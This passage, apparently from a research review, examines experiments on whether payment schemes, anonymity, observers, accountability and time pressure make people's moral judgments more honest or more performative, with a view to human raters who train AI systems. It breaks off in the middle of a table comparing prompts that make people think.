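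The serum's formula can hardly explain the coin result. It rewards honesty when people can infer something about others' answers from their own, which they can't do with a private coin toss. If everyone predicts 50% heads and reports honestly, both answers score zero. If the serum group had predicted 50% heads, the 53% they reported would have made "heads" pay slightly better. Participants were more likely responding to the announcement. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that the version without visible scores may work through "nothing more than the threat of an honesty measuring algorithm", and that the threat of an angry god might work as well.

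### Claiming to know things that do not exist

People also exaggerate to look good, which is closer to performative judgment than lying for a cent is. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which names, terms and products they recognised. A third of the items were made up, such as the film *School for Dogs*. Some participants earned money for every item they claimed to recognise (10 cents in the first experiment, 25 in the second), some were scored with the serum, and some had both. The table shows how many of the made-up items they claimed to recognise.

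| Incentive | First experiment (133 people) | Second experiment (117 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 24% |
| Paid per item recognised | 42% | 55% |
| Serum | 14% | 13% |
| Serum and paid per item | 14% | 16% |

Recognition of real items hardly changed under the serum (57% against 58% in the first experiment, and 54% against 58% in the second), so the serum did more than make people cautious. In the second experiment, it also reduced claims about world leaders, language and life sciences by an average of 8 percentage points, compared with 3 for drinks and films. Knowing a foreign president is more flattering than knowing a brand of rum, so the serum seems to have reduced answers people gave partly to look good.

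A third experiment came closest to testing the payments themselves. Its 27 participants read nothing about honesty or truth scores and saw only how much they had earned after each item. They claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on, and by the last quarter they claimed no more than people who had read the explanation. This suggests that people can learn from the payments alone, but the group was tiny. The payments were also based on the scores of an earlier, mostly honest group, so participants could not shift the scores by exaggerating together.

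When exaggeration is common, the formula can score it higher than honesty. For the first experiment, Weaver and Prelec calculated how the formula would have scored the participants who were paid only to exaggerate. Claiming to know an invented item would have scored +0.23 on average, and denying it +0.08. The theory predicts this failure when many people perform and the group underestimates how many.

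In their last experiment, on generosity, 114 people voted on whether everyone in their group should give $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US agency that funds the arts. Support was 44% when the vote was real and 76% when it was hypothetical. Adding the serum to the hypothetical vote brought support down to 47%, or 50% among people who had practised with it on another task.

This trial comes closest to showing that the serum can make people drop a flattering moral position and say what they would really do. But its groups averaged fewer than 30 people, and an earlier study that Weaver and Prelec cite found that the serum only partly removed this kind of exaggeration. The formula also paid participants more for claiming to be generous. In the serum group without practice, a vote in favour scored +0.35 and a vote against scored −0.10. Participants seem to have voted as they did because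 they believed, wrongly in this case, that honesty would earn them more.

### Admitting misconduct

Researchers have also used the serum to ask psychologists about their misconduct. They e-mailed a survey to 5,964 academic psychologists at major US universities, and 2,155 responded. Respondents reported whether they had ever engaged in each of ten questionable research practices, from leaving measures out of a paper to falsifying data. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers could not pay individuals for their scores. Instead, they told one group that more truthful answers would mean a larger donation to a charity of the respondent's choice. Donations for the control group did not depend on the answers.

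Under the serum, the share who admitted to stopping data collection early because they had found the result they wanted rose from 15.6% to 22.5%, and the share who admitted to presenting an unexpected finding as one they had predicted rose from 27% to 35%. Of the ten practices, only these two showed differences clearly larger than chance after correction for the number of comparisons. Admissions of falsifying data rose from 0.6% to 1.7%, which could be chance. Most respondents considered leaving out measures defensible, and admissions of it barely changed.

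Nobody knows how many psychologists had done these things, so the result shows greater honesty only if hardly anyone falsely confesses. That assumption seems reasonable for misconduct, but when people judge someone else's behaviour, a researcher cannot assume in advance which answer they are reluctant to give.

### Seven philosophical cases

Schoenegger's 2021 experiment applied the Bayesian Truth Serum to questions closer to those that AI raters face. In it, 402 people read seven short cases or statements from published philosophy experiments and said how far they agreed with a claim about each. The topics were knowledge gained by luck, modesty, policies that nudge people's choices, the permissibility of torture, the nature of truth, moral responsibility, and determinism. About half answered under the serum.

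Answers changed significantly on luck, nudging, truth and determinism, but not on torture, moral responsibility or modesty, which are the most plainly moral of the seven topics. On the torture question, 68% of the control group and 70% of the serum group were on the "agree" side of the scale. Schoenegger warns against drawing conclusions from the difference between topics, because the experiment was not designed to compare them.

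The changes also had no consistent direction. In one case, a man learns to change a light bulb from a manual that, by luck, is the only reliable copy in the library. The share who neither agreed nor disagreed that he knows how to change a bulb rose from 5% to 27%. On truth and determinism, answers moved towards the ends of the scale. The four changes may not all have been real. The main statistical test treated the control group's answers as an exact benchmark, although they came from a sample of only 191 people. A test that allowed for chance in both groups found changes on only two topics, luck and truth.

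Any such change could also have causes other than the promise to reward honesty. People in the serum group could earn more, and they had to predict other people's answers, which might make them reconsider their own. Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, separated these possibilities in a 2022 *registered report*, a study whose method and analysis other researchers review and fix before the data are collected. They assigned 706 people to four conditions:

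| Condition | Bonus for the top third | Predictions made alongside each answer | Promise to reward truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | No | No | No |
| Additional money | Yes, for "quality" | No | No |
| Prediction | No | Yes | No |
| Serum | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Groups that didn't make predictions alongside their answers made them at the end, so that everyone did the same amount of work. If higher pay had caused the earlier changes, the additional-money group should have differed from the no-incentive group, and if thinking about other people had caused them, the prediction group should have differed from that same group.

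The serum group did not differ significantly from the no-incentive group on any of the seven topics, so the combination of bonus, predictions and promise had no detectable effect. Modesty came closest to significance, with a p-value of 0.007006 against a threshold of 0.007.

Extra money alone changed nothing either. In an unplanned analysis, the prediction group differed from the no-incentive group on one topic, truth. A few other pairs of conditions differed on one or two topics, but no two conditions differed on anything when the tests allowed for chance variation in both groups. Schoenegger and Verheyen suspect that predicting other people's answers has some influence of its own, but their evidence is weak.

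A small effect remains possible. In the published reviews collected by Ostojic (2022), *Reassessing the use of the Bayesian Truth Serum as an incentive-compatible design*, the panel's statistician, Zoltan Dienes, points out that the study was planned to detect differences about as large as the original ones. The differences it found were on average only slightly smaller than those, so it could not rule out every effect of interest. Schoenegger and Verheyen therefore reserve judgment on whether researchers should use the serum. The questions may also have drawn few dishonest answers for the serum to correct, since few people have a reason to lie to a stranger about determinism.

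### A trial that went the wrong way

In *Does Truth Pay?*, a registered report, Neville and Williams (2025) chose questions that people do have a reason to lie about. They asked 877 people how far they agreed with ten statements on inequality, sexism and ageing, such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups." Each answer was scored from 1 to 5, giving a total between 10 and 50. Higher totals meant more agreement with views the researchers considered socially undesirable. The researchers predicted that the serum would raise the totals because people would admit to more of these views.

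Everyone predicted other people's answers after each question, so the groups differed only in the instructions and the bonus. The survey had two parts, at least two days apart. In the serum groups, the top-scoring half earned 50 pence for each part. One group received all its bonuses at the end. The other received the first bonus between the two parts, because Neville and Williams thought people might trust the scheme more once they had seen it pay.

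Agreement with the undesirable statements fell from an average total of 25.0 without the serum to 23.1 with it and 22.9 with the serum and the interim payment. The effect size d, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, was −0.36, between what researchers usually call small (0.2) and medium (0.5). Neville and Williams had planned to test only for a rise, so their prediction formally failed, but a supplementary analysis gave strong evidence that the fall was real. The interim payment made no difference.

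The small bonus is a poor explanation for this, because a payment too weak to outweigh the discomfort of an unpopular answer should leave answers unchanged, not make them more respectable. Neville and Williams also suggest that participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, because they knew someone would scrutinise their answers. This fits the direction of the change, and it would mean that the promise to detect honesty made people more concerned with how their answers looked.

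Another possibility is that Neville and Williams misjudged which answers were desirable. Most participants were between 25 and 44, and among them the statement that younger people are usually more productive may be the conventional view. Disagreeing with it could then reflect second thoughts. The time people took offers little support for this. The serum group without the interim payment spent longer on the first part, but total times did not differ.

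Another possible explanation is that the serum made people less prone to careless yes-saying. Four of the ten statements showed clear differences, and on all four people agreed less under the serum. They agreed less that men lack women's chances in the job market, that doctors spend too much time on sickly older people, and that younger people are more productive, and all three changes look respectable. But the fourth statement was "Men are not particularly discriminated against", where agreement was supposed to be the respectable answer. Nine of the ten statements were worded so that agreement raised the total, so less yes-saying would lower the total without anyone becoming more or less candid about prejudice. Only one statement was worded the other way, so this is a guess, but a trial with equal numbers of both kinds could test it.

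### Testing an instruction

Almost none of these participants knew the formula. Schoenegger says that such an experiment measures the effect of the instructions, and that the formula only decides afterwards who gets the bonus. The main exceptions are the groups that saw scores or payments as they went along. Of these, only Weaver and Prelec's 27 uninformed participants had to rely on the payments alone. We therefore cannot judge the mathematics by the disappointing results on opinions or the good results on coins.

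Explaining the formula to raters might not help. Economists studied a different scoring rule, used for stated probabilities, and found that giving people clear information about the incentives led to error rates above 40%. People told the truth most often when the researchers withheld the numbers behind the incentives.

In the trials where the instruction worked, it was easy to guess that honesty would mean fewer heads, fewer familiar names, a less generous vote and more confessions. A person who only wanted to seem honest would have changed their answers in the same direction as someone who had become honest. The apology case has no such obvious honest answer. A rater who hears that an algorithm is measuring her truthfulness might choose the reply she really prefers, or she might choose the scolding one because it seems like the choice of a person with integrity.

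### Lie detectors and oaths

Psychologists tried a cruder version of the same idea decades earlier. In the *bogus pipeline*, a researcher attaches a participant to a machine and falsely claims that it can detect lies. *Unraveling honest responding*, a systematic review of ways to reduce social desirability bias, describes one experiment in which researchers taped sensors to people's cheeks and wrists and connected them to a machine that lit up. They told the control group that the sensors measured muscle activity. They told the other participants that the sensors detected muscle movements associated with deception, and gave them a fake calibration test.

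Weaver and Prelec report that people often answer more truthfully under the bogus pipeline because they believe that someone is monitoring their answers. The method requires a laboratory and deceiving participants, so it is unsuitable for raters who work from home for months. The serum avoids the worst of the deception because the researchers actually calculate the scores and pay the bonuses. However, Neville and Williams told participants that the algorithm determines "how truthfully you answer", which it cannot do for a single answer. Weaver and Prelec note that a low score on one question does not mean that the person lied.

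An honesty oath is simpler than the serum. Weaver and Prelec compared the two among 70 people who could earn 15 cents for every item they claimed to recognise. Those who had signed an oath on their honour claimed to know 52% of the invented items, against 21% under the serum. The comparison had no group without either method, so it cannot show that the oath was useless. In earlier work that Weaver and Prelec discuss, a signed oath brought people's bids closer to their true valuations and reduced inflated pledges to protect dolphins. Nobody in that work was paid to exaggerate, so their situation was closer to that of a rater who earns the same whichever reply she picks.

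Oaths and payments both have limited effect on people who deceive themselves. Weaver and Prelec distinguish deliberate efforts to impress others from self-deception that protects a person's self-esteem, and they doubt that even large rewards would correct some unconscious distortions. A rater who sincerely sees herself as someone who objects to snooping will not think she is breaking an oath by saying so. For stigmatised topics, Weaver and Prelec suggest anonymity may work better than the serum. The two are hard to combine because each payment depends on a person's answers. The psychologists' survey avoided this problem by paying a charity instead.

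### Moral ratings for AI

No published trial seems to have tested the serum on moral ratings used to train AI systems. Liu and colleagues studied a similar subject, paying 90 people to judge pairs of replies from a dataset on AI safety. But they paid the bonus for correctly answering every golden question, a question with a known answer, so it rewarded care on those questions. Half of the participants got golden questions that looked like ordinary comparisons, and the rest got ones that told them which answer to choose. The ordinary-looking questions identified careful raters better.

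*Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) used a simplified serum to encourage careful, truthful judgments about the fairness of algorithms, with a $5 "honesty bonus" for the top-scoring 10%. It cited earlier work, including Weaver and Prelec's, as validation, but that work did not establish that the serum improves moral judgments. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the serum's score as a training reward to discourage AI models from telling users what they want to hear, which does not change how human raters answer.

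A developer could fill the gap by running Schoenegger and Verheyen's four conditions on pairs of replies like those in the apology case. The trial would also need an outside measure of sincerity, such as whether raters' judgments match their choices when those choices require them to give something up. Without such a measure, a change in the ratings would show that the instruction had an effect, but not whether raters had become more honest or were trying to impress a different audience.

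## Experiments that change who is watching

Payment schemes are meant to outweigh a rater's wish to look good. A developer might instead remove the audience the rater wants to impress. That helps only if audiences change moral judgments, which researchers have tested with dilemmas about killing, punishments that cost the punisher money, and real petitions to get people fired.

### Dilemmas in front of others

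People who refuse to kill one person to save several others come across as warmer but less competent than people who accept the killing. *The strategic moral self* (Rom and Conway, 2018) reports seven studies of whether people know this and act on it. In one, 373 people said whether it would be acceptable to smother a baby whose crying would give away a group in hiding. About half then imagined that someone had been wrongly told they gave the opposite answer. They expected this person to judge their warmth by the false report, so those who had accepted the killing expected to seem warmer than those who had refused.

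In another study, 200 Americans imagined an interview for a prestigious scholarship. Half read that the foundation wanted someone good-natured and helpful, and half read that it wanted someone skilled and ambitious. Everyone then considered a vaccine dilemma in which causing harm would lead to the best overall outcome, and gave three answers on a scale from 1 (harm is not appropriate) to 7 (harm is appropriate).

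| Average answer | Foundation values warmth | Foundation values competence |
|---|---|---|
| What the interviewers want to hear | 4.60 | 5.64 |
| Private judgment | 5.28 | 5.16 |
| What they would say in the interview | 4.37 | 5.40 |

The private judgments hardly differ, but the interview answers differ by about 0.45 standard deviations. Most of the shift came from people trying to seem warm, whose answers moved almost a full point from their private view.

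This is good evidence that people know how to adjust a moral verdict for an audience, but weaker evidence that they do so in practice, because the interview was not real. Participants gave the private and public answers one after the other, which may have suggested that the two should differ, and the researchers saw even the private answers.

In another of the studies, with a less imaginary audience, researchers told 120 people in Germany that they were measuring either logical reasoning or emotional competency. Those in the logic group accepted harm more (4.74 against 4.06). Rom's 2017 dissertation, *Impression Formation and Impression Management*, which contains the full manuscript, gives the effect size as d = 1.70, but the reported averages and standard deviations imply about 0.46. The instructions may also have led people to think more logically or more emotionally, without any wish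 to impress.

In *Social observation increases deontological judgments in moral dilemmas* (Lee, Sul and Kim, 2018), the observers were people the participants had seen. Half of the 48 students in South Korea were told that, because of a technical problem, two experimenters in another cubicle would watch and record their answers. The others were told that the computer would encrypt their answers and keep them anonymous. In dilemmas about direct bodily harm, the observed group refused the harm 64% of the time and the anonymous group 52% (d = 0.70). Observed participants were also less confident and slower, averaging 3.2 seconds against 2.6. Lee and colleagues had predicted the delay, reasoning that managing an impression takes effort. This is another reason not to assume that slow answers are thoughtful.

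With 24 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.3, and a larger replication failed. FORRT's atlas of replications lists this 2026 study by Szumowska and colleagues under the original paper's title, *Social observation increases deontological judgments in moral dilemmas*, and the statistics it gives imply about 156 participants. The original's main finding was that observation made more difference to dilemmas about bodily harm than to other kinds, but the replication did not find this pattern. Simulated observers do not seem to work either, since *You can't judge me!* reports that observers in a virtual environment did not influence moral judgments.

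### Punishment in front of others

The evidence is stronger when people can punish someone. In *Audience effects on moralistic punishment*, Kurzban, DeScioli and O'Brien (2007) showed participants the result of a game between two strangers. One had cooperated, and the other had exploited this to leave with $30 while the cooperator got nothing. Each of 87 participants received $10 and could spend any part of it to reduce the cheat's winnings by $3 per dollar, keeping the rest.

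| Who would know the decision | Participants | Share who punished | Average spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 31 | 42% | $1.06 |
| The experimenter | 26 | 65% | $2.54 |
| The experimenters and the other participants | 30 | 67% | $3.17 |

Both audiences raised spending by about 0.7 standard deviations. The difference between them could easily be due to chance, so a single reviewer may affect a rater as much as a crowd does. An earlier experiment with 43 participants had a similar result, though its main test fell just short of statistical significance.

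When Kurzban and colleagues asked participants to explain their decisions, nobody mentioned being watched. Independent judges rated the explanations from the observed groups as angrier. At least one person who had to announce a decision to the room lied about it. The participants may have been hiding their motive, or an audience may make people angrier, in which case raters would not know they were performing.

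Even the anonymous $1.06 may overstate how much uninvolved people want to punish. *Do humans really punish altruistically* describes an experiment designed to exclude artefacts that could have inflated earlier results. Victims of unfair treatment punished the person responsible, but witnesses, whose position raters are nearly always in, did not. The witnesses felt more envy of what the unfair person had gained than moral anger.

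*How reputation does (and does not) drive people to punish without looking* (Jordan and Kteily, 2023) reports four studies with 10,343 Americans that moved from games to politics. Participants could sign a real petition, such as one calling for a university to fire a professor over racist comments. Before deciding, they could read articles that took the other side. Other participants from the same political party judged them and decided how much of 50 cents to share with them.

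On a scale from 0 to 100, judges who were Democrats rated signers 24 points above non-signers, and Republicans rated them 22 points above. In this experiment, the audience produced snap moralism as well as performance. When participants knew that a judge would see whether they signed, more of them signed, and more signed without reading the other side.

*Punitive but Discerning* (Jordan and Kteily, 2024), a later paper by the same researchers, qualifies this. An audience made people more punitive even when it was unclear whether the target deserved punishment, but it raised punishment at least as much when the target clearly did, so people still distinguished between the two cases. An audience may therefore distort raters' judgments less when a developer asks which of two acts is worse than when the developer asks whether an act is wrong at all.

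### Habits that survive anonymity

People may keep up behaviour they developed for an audience even when no one is watching. Jordan and Rand (2019), in *Signaling when no one is watching*, argue that people's reputations are at stake so often that many don't check whether they are at stake in a given situation. To test this, they kept participants anonymous and varied how much an observer would have learned from a show of outrage.

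Participants in these online experiments rated their outrage, on a scale from 0 to 100, at a stranger who had refused to share 30 cents. Some were also given 30 cents that they could share with somebody else. Sharing money would be better evidence of good character to an observer than outrage at a selfish stranger, so outrage matters less to the reputation of people who have had the chance to share. If people ignored their reputations when anonymous, having this chance would not affect their outrage. Across seven experiments with 8,440 people, average outrage was 35 without the chance to share and 30 with it.

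The difference is small (d is about 0.17) and the evidence is indirect. Having to decide about one's own 30 cents might also make a person more understanding of someone who kept theirs, or wary of hypocrisy. Jordan and Rand found that the difference did not come only from people who tended not to share, which is some evidence that these reactions were not the whole explanation.

In related experiments where punishing cost money, the chance to share had more effect on less deliberative people, as one would expect if the response were a habit. The same pattern did not appear for outrage, which is free to express. Rating a reply is closer to expressing outrage than to paying for a punishment, so telling raters to think harder may not break the habit.

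Bénabou and Henkel point out that self-image also matters without an observer. Reminding raters of their moral standards may not be a way to use this, because the best-known experiment with such reminders did not replicate. *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (2018) combined 19 repetitions, in which a total of 4,674 participants had a chance to cheat on a puzzle task. Those given a moral reminder claimed to have solved an average of 0.11 more puzzles than those given a neutral one. The moral reminder was expected to reduce the number claimed, and the difference could be due to chance.

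People also differ in how much they care about observers. In *Measuring Image Concerns*, Henry and Sonntag designed a game to measure this for each person. About a third of their sample appeared completely insensitive to what others thought, and another third appeared strongly concerned. Anonymity would then change some raters' answers a lot and others' not at all, so the average effect would be a poor predictor of any one rater's response.

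### One price or a list of prices

The form of the question also affects how much an audience distorts the answer. *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns* (Bénabou, Falk and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways to measure how much someone would give up to do good. A *direct* question offers a single choice, such as between €100 for yourself and a donation to a charity. A *price list* asks for a choice between the donation and each of many sums, say from €0 to €200. The researchers then draw one sum at random and carry out the choice the person made for it.

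In their model, a person weighs the good deed, its cost and the impression it makes. If the size of the good deed is fixed, the person's payoff is

$$(v - c)\,a + \mu\,\hat{v}(a)$$

Here a is 1 for doing good and 0 for taking the money, c is the sum given up by doing good, and v is what the good deed is worth to the person. An observer, who may be the person's later self, sees the choice and forms an estimate of v, written v̂(a). The weight μ is how much the person cares about that estimate.

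Suppose Alice values the donation at €80 and Bob at €20, half of people are like Alice and half like Bob, and the list draws evenly from €0 to €200. The first case is a weak image concern, μ = 0.1, where each extra euro of apparent generosity is worth 10 cents.

- **Direct question:** asked to give up €22, Bob agrees. The donation costs him €2 more than it is worth to him. But Alice also agrees, so an observer can't tell them apart and estimates the average value, €50. Appearing to value the donation at €50 instead of €20 is worth €3 to Bob.
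- **Price list:** to pass for Alice, Bob would have to choose the donation over every sum up to €80. There is a 30% chance that the draw falls between €20 and €80, and he would then overpay by €30 on average, so the pretence costs him €9. It is worth only €6, so he answers truthfully. Alice does too.

With a strong image concern, the advantage reverses. If μ = 3, Bob is certain to agree to a direct question only when the price is below €110, but on the list he chooses the donation over every sum up to €200. The largest sum is €180 more than the donation is worth to him, though the sum drawn will usually be smaller. He has a 90% chance of overpaying, by €90 on average, so the claim has an expected cost of €81. He accepts this because being taken for an average person instead of a Bob is worth €90 to him. Alice makes the same claim, so both look like people who would not give up the donation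 at any price.

Bénabou and colleagues tested this on about 700 people, who chose between money for themselves and a €350 donation to a charity in India. The donation would pay to treat five tuberculosis patients, which statistically saves one life. In the private groups, nobody could link a choice to a name, even when paying the participants. The other groups knew that people would observe and judge their choices. These are the shares who gave up €100 for the donation:

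| | Direct question | Price list |
|---|---|---|
| Private | 59% | 48% |
| Observed | 63% | 72% |

Observation raised giving by 4 percentage points with the direct question and by 24 with the list. The model predicts this reversal, but it is significant only at the 6–7% level, and Bénabou and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. In a further experiment, 366 people chose between money and a university voucher, a choice that has no bearing on their character, and the two formats gave similar results.

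Nobody knows how many participants would have donated if they had no concern for their image, so the claim that one format is less biased comes from the model. If the model is right, the choice of format matters to anyone who tests moral verdicts against costly choices, such as giving up part of a fee. A list of sums would suit raters whose choices are really private, and a single sum would be safer if somebody will see the answers.

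### What surveys gain from anonymity

Survey researchers have long dealt with the same problem in questions about drugs, voting and prejudice. One of their simplest remedies is to have respondents fill in the answers themselves, since people tend to admit more on a form or a screen than to an interviewer. Most raters already work alone at a screen, so developers have little left to gain from this.

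Stronger methods hide the answer even from the researcher. In a *list experiment*, half of the participants see four ordinary statements and say how many they agree with, but not which. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "It is fine to read a partner's messages". If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 30% agree with the sensitive one. Only people who agree with all five statements or with none reveal their own opinion of it.

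This protection makes the estimate noisier. If 1,000 people take part and their totals have a standard deviation of about one statement, the estimate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, compared with at most 1.6 for a direct question. With a sample of that size, a list experiment is more accurate than a direct question only if people's direct answers are off by more than about 6 points.

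*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, a 2020 paper by Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor, pooled 30 years of list experiments and compared them with direct questions. The differences were typically smaller than 10 percentage points, and on some topics they were about zero. In a 2022 paper, Patrick Kuhn and Nick Vivyan checked both methods against records of whether people had voted, which let them count errors of every kind. List experiments in two countries produced so many careless or confused answers that direct questions were more accurate overall, even though some people lied when asked directly.

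*Randomized response* uses chance to hide each rater's true preference. In one version, a rater tosses two coins in private and picks the reply she prefers unless both land heads, in which case she picks the other. No one else can tell from a single choice which reply she prefers. If 70% of raters prefer the helpful reply to the user who read her partner's messages, 60% will pick it, because 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.60. The developer knows how often the coin tosses reverse a choice and can work backwards to 70%. The developer can build the same correction into a reward model, but needs between four and five times as many ratings to get the same precision as without the coins.

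The best test of these methods on a moral question used a 2011 referendum in which Mississippi voters rejected an anti-abortion amendment to the state constitution. Bryn Rosenfeld, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro asked voters afterwards how they had voted, using direct questions and three indirect methods, and compared the answers with the official count. Direct questions substantially understated the vote against the amendment. The indirect methods came much closer, and randomized response was among the most accurate. Researchers rarely know the true distribution of something this close to a moral opinion. However, the study asked about a past vote, on a topic where voters had reason to fear their neighbours' disapproval.

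Randomized response also relies on people following odd instructions. A rater who wants to look principled may pick the scolding reply even when the coin flips require the other one. Other raters may get confused, so a rise in embarrassing answers does not prove that people have become more honest. In 2017, Marc Höglinger and Andreas Diekmann tested a popular variant with questions to which almost nobody could truthfully answer yes, such as whether they had ever had a certain rare disease. The variant produced a noticeable number of false admissions.

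### Anonymity and carelessness

People who know that nobody can trace their answers also have less reason to take care over them. Yphtach Lelkes and colleagues tested this in three studies of college students, published in 2012 as *Complete Anonymity Compromises the Accuracy of Self-Reports*. Complete anonymity sometimes led students to report more undesirable things about themselves, but it consistently made their reports less accurate and increased *satisficing*, which means taking shortcuts such as choosing the first acceptable answer. The students were reporting facts about themselves. Moral judgments also take effort, so they may suffer in the same way, though nobody can check whether they are accurate.

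*Accountability*, the expectation of having to justify one's judgment to someone, can have the opposite effect. Jennifer Lerner, Julie Goldberg and Philip Tetlock studied this in *Sober Second Thought* (1998). Participants watched either a film clip that made them angry or a neutral one, then judged unrelated cases in which somebody's negligence had injured another person. Some expected to explain their judgments to an interviewer afterwards, while the rest were anonymous.

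Anger from the film made anonymous participants more punitive towards people who had nothing to do with it. Accountable participants felt just as angry, but their anger influenced their choice of punishment less, and they paid more attention to whether the person in the case had acted freely. Expecting an interview reduced snap moral judgments in this study, although having an audience increased punishment in the experiments by Kurzban and colleagues.

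The difference probably lies in what people could guess about the audience. In 1999, Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*. They concluded that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learn of it before they form an opinion, and when the audience

- has views that they don't know,
- wants an accurate judgment,
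- cares about how they reached it more than about the result,
- is reasonably well informed, and
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

When people know what their audience thinks, accountability produces conformity, because agreeing is easiest. If they learn about the audience only after committing themselves, they tend to defend what they have already said. More effort can also make a judgment worse, because accountable people sometimes give weight to irrelevant details when they try to use all the information in front of them.

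Rating work often doesn't meet these conditions. Raters can infer what the audience thinks from a guide that calls for warm replies, and a reviewer who marks verdicts as right or wrong cares about the result. A rater who has to defend a verdict after the reviewer has rejected it is held accountable too late.

Jordan and Kteily's petition studies suggest that it is better to let the judge see both whether people signed and whether they had read the opposing articles. Participants who knew the judge would see both read more of the other side than those whose reading was hidden. Signing without reading did not increase further, and in some comparisons it fell. These participants had guessed correctly what judges would like, since Democrats rated signers who had spent little time on the other side about 10 points lower than signers who had spent more, and Republicans rated them about 5 points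 lower.

The approval was weaker among people with strong political convictions. Strongly partisan Republicans rated the two kinds of signer about equally. Judges from both parties also saw signers who hadn't looked as more loyal to the cause, though less fair and less competent. A reviewer who wants loyalty could therefore discourage raters from reading, even if the reading is visible. A rater can also open an article just for show, without considering it.

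### The case for public answers

Some philosophers would go further and make the verdicts themselves public. The political theorist Jon Elster argues that people who speak in public can't openly appeal to their own interests and have to offer reasons that anyone could accept. Even hypocrites are constrained by this, because they look bad if they publicly defend a principle and then abandon it as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Elster calls this the civilising force of hypocrisy.

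In the apology case, a rater might choose the scolding reply because she enjoys seeing the user told off. If the rater's answer were public, she would have to give a better reason, perhaps that the partner's privacy matters. That reason would put her under pressure to choose the scolding reply again when the user is a man, or a friend of hers. Publicity might make her verdicts more consistent even if her reasons were insincere.

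Elster also describes the disadvantages of public debate, using two assemblies that wrote constitutions. The American convention of 1787 met in secret, so delegates could change their minds without embarrassment. The French assembly that began work in 1789 debated in front of noisy spectators, which encouraged appeals to principle but also grandstanding, and made positions harder to abandon. A person who can't back down in public will find it difficult to reach a reflective judgment.

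The argument also fits raters' work poorly. Publicity restrains people who want something they can't decently ask for, such as a lower tax on their own land. Raters usually gain nothing from how a stranger's case turns out. Their main private interest in the verdict is looking good, and publicity strengthens that interest. A demand for impartial reasons wouldn't exclude the scolding reply either, because respect for privacy is an impartial reason.

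Public reasons can also be part of the performance. In the last of Rom and Conway's seven studies, 401 people read another person's answer to the crying baby dilemma, with a short explanation. Whichever answer the person gave, participants saw him as warmer if he explained it emotionally and more competent if he explained it logically. So a rater who has to publish her reasons can use them to repair any damage her verdict does to her image.

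### The client as audience

For most paid raters, the important audience is the client rather than the public, because the client can reject their work, withhold payment and stop sending more. A rater whose name never appears in a published dataset may still be fully visible to the client through an account number, a reviewer and monitoring software. A developer that calls ratings anonymous may mean only that outsiders can't see who gave them.

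Making raters anonymous to the client would first require separating the people who read their verdicts from the people who pay them. Bénabou and colleagues did this in their private groups, and Kurzban and colleagues did it with sealed envelopes and a closed bin. In rating work, the platform could keep the names and handle payment, while the client received verdicts without account numbers. Time stamps and written comments would also need care, since either can identify a rater who works on the same project for months.

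The client would also have to give up the power to refuse payment for an unpopular verdict, because that power would influence raters even if the client never learned their names. The platform could still hold raters accountable for how they worked by rejecting submissions for faults unrelated to moral opinion, such as failing golden questions or not opening the conversation. The platform would have to run these checks itself, because checking a rater's consistency requires linking her answers, and the linked answers would help the client recognise her.

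Raters would also have to believe that their answers were anonymous. In a laboratory, they can watch their envelope drop into the bin, but online they have only the platform's word. Randomized response avoids much of this problem because raters toss the coins themselves, but it requires four or five times as many ratings, which few developers are likely to pay for.

Even a completely anonymous rater would still see the client's guide, and may follow it out of habit or a desire to do the job well. A developer who wants the rater's own opinion would need to ask for it before the rater reads the guide.

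## Experiments that change how long and how hard people think

A rater can still judge carelessly when nobody is watching. Psychologists have tried to make people think harder by imposing waits, asking for written explanations, paying for correct answers and teaching them about common mistakes. They have also hurried people, which tends to change their answers, whereas slowing people down often has no effect.

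### Haste and virtuous answers

Haste makes people careless, and it may also make their answers more performative. In *Rushing to Appear Virtuous*, Protzko, Zedelius and Schooler (2019) asked 1,500 Americans whether ten statements about themselves, such as "I have never intensely disliked anyone", were true. Few people can honestly give the virtuous answer to all ten, so a high score suggests that someone is trying to look good. Half the participants had to answer each question in under 11 seconds, and the other half had to think for more than 11 seconds. The hurried group gave an average of 5.07 virtuous answers and the slow group 4.72 (d = 0.14). In a second sample of 1,500, the averages were 4.89 and 4.61 (d = 0.11).

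Telling people to go slowly did not make them more candid than giving them no instruction about time. Protzko and colleagues compared the two in a further test with 1,500 people. The averages were 4.55 and 4.72, respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A developer might therefore benefit from removing time pressure but not from adding a delay. However, this was a weak test of delay, because many people ignore such an instruction. In the first study, only 43% of those told to go slowly complied.

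The effect of haste is also small, about a third of one answer out of ten. The statements were about the participants themselves, and someone who claims to be a good listener when rushed won't necessarily condemn a stranger when rushed.

Protzko and colleagues think that people present themselves well out of habit and need time to override it. This fits Jordan and Rand's evidence that people express some outrage out of habit, even when anonymous. But the explanation seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' experiment, in which observed participants took longer to answer. Both could be right if people present themselves well in familiar ways without thinking, but have to think to work out what a particular audience wants.

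Isler and Yilmaz (2022), in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, suggest a simpler explanation, that time pressure makes people reason less well and self-flattering answers may be a by-product. In their data, people who reasoned worse described themselves slightly more favourably, but the correlation was only −0.04.

### Which prompts make people think

Isler and Yilmaz also ran the largest comparison of ways to make people think more or less. They assigned 3,667 adults in the UK to 18 conditions and gave them five reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 pence, but it costs 5. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had relied on reason rather than gut feeling.

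The table shows most of the techniques. The averages come from the published score distributions, and the d values compare each group with people who solved the problems without special instructions.

| What participants had to do | Average correct, out of 5 | Effect on score (d) | Effect on self-rated use of reason (d) |
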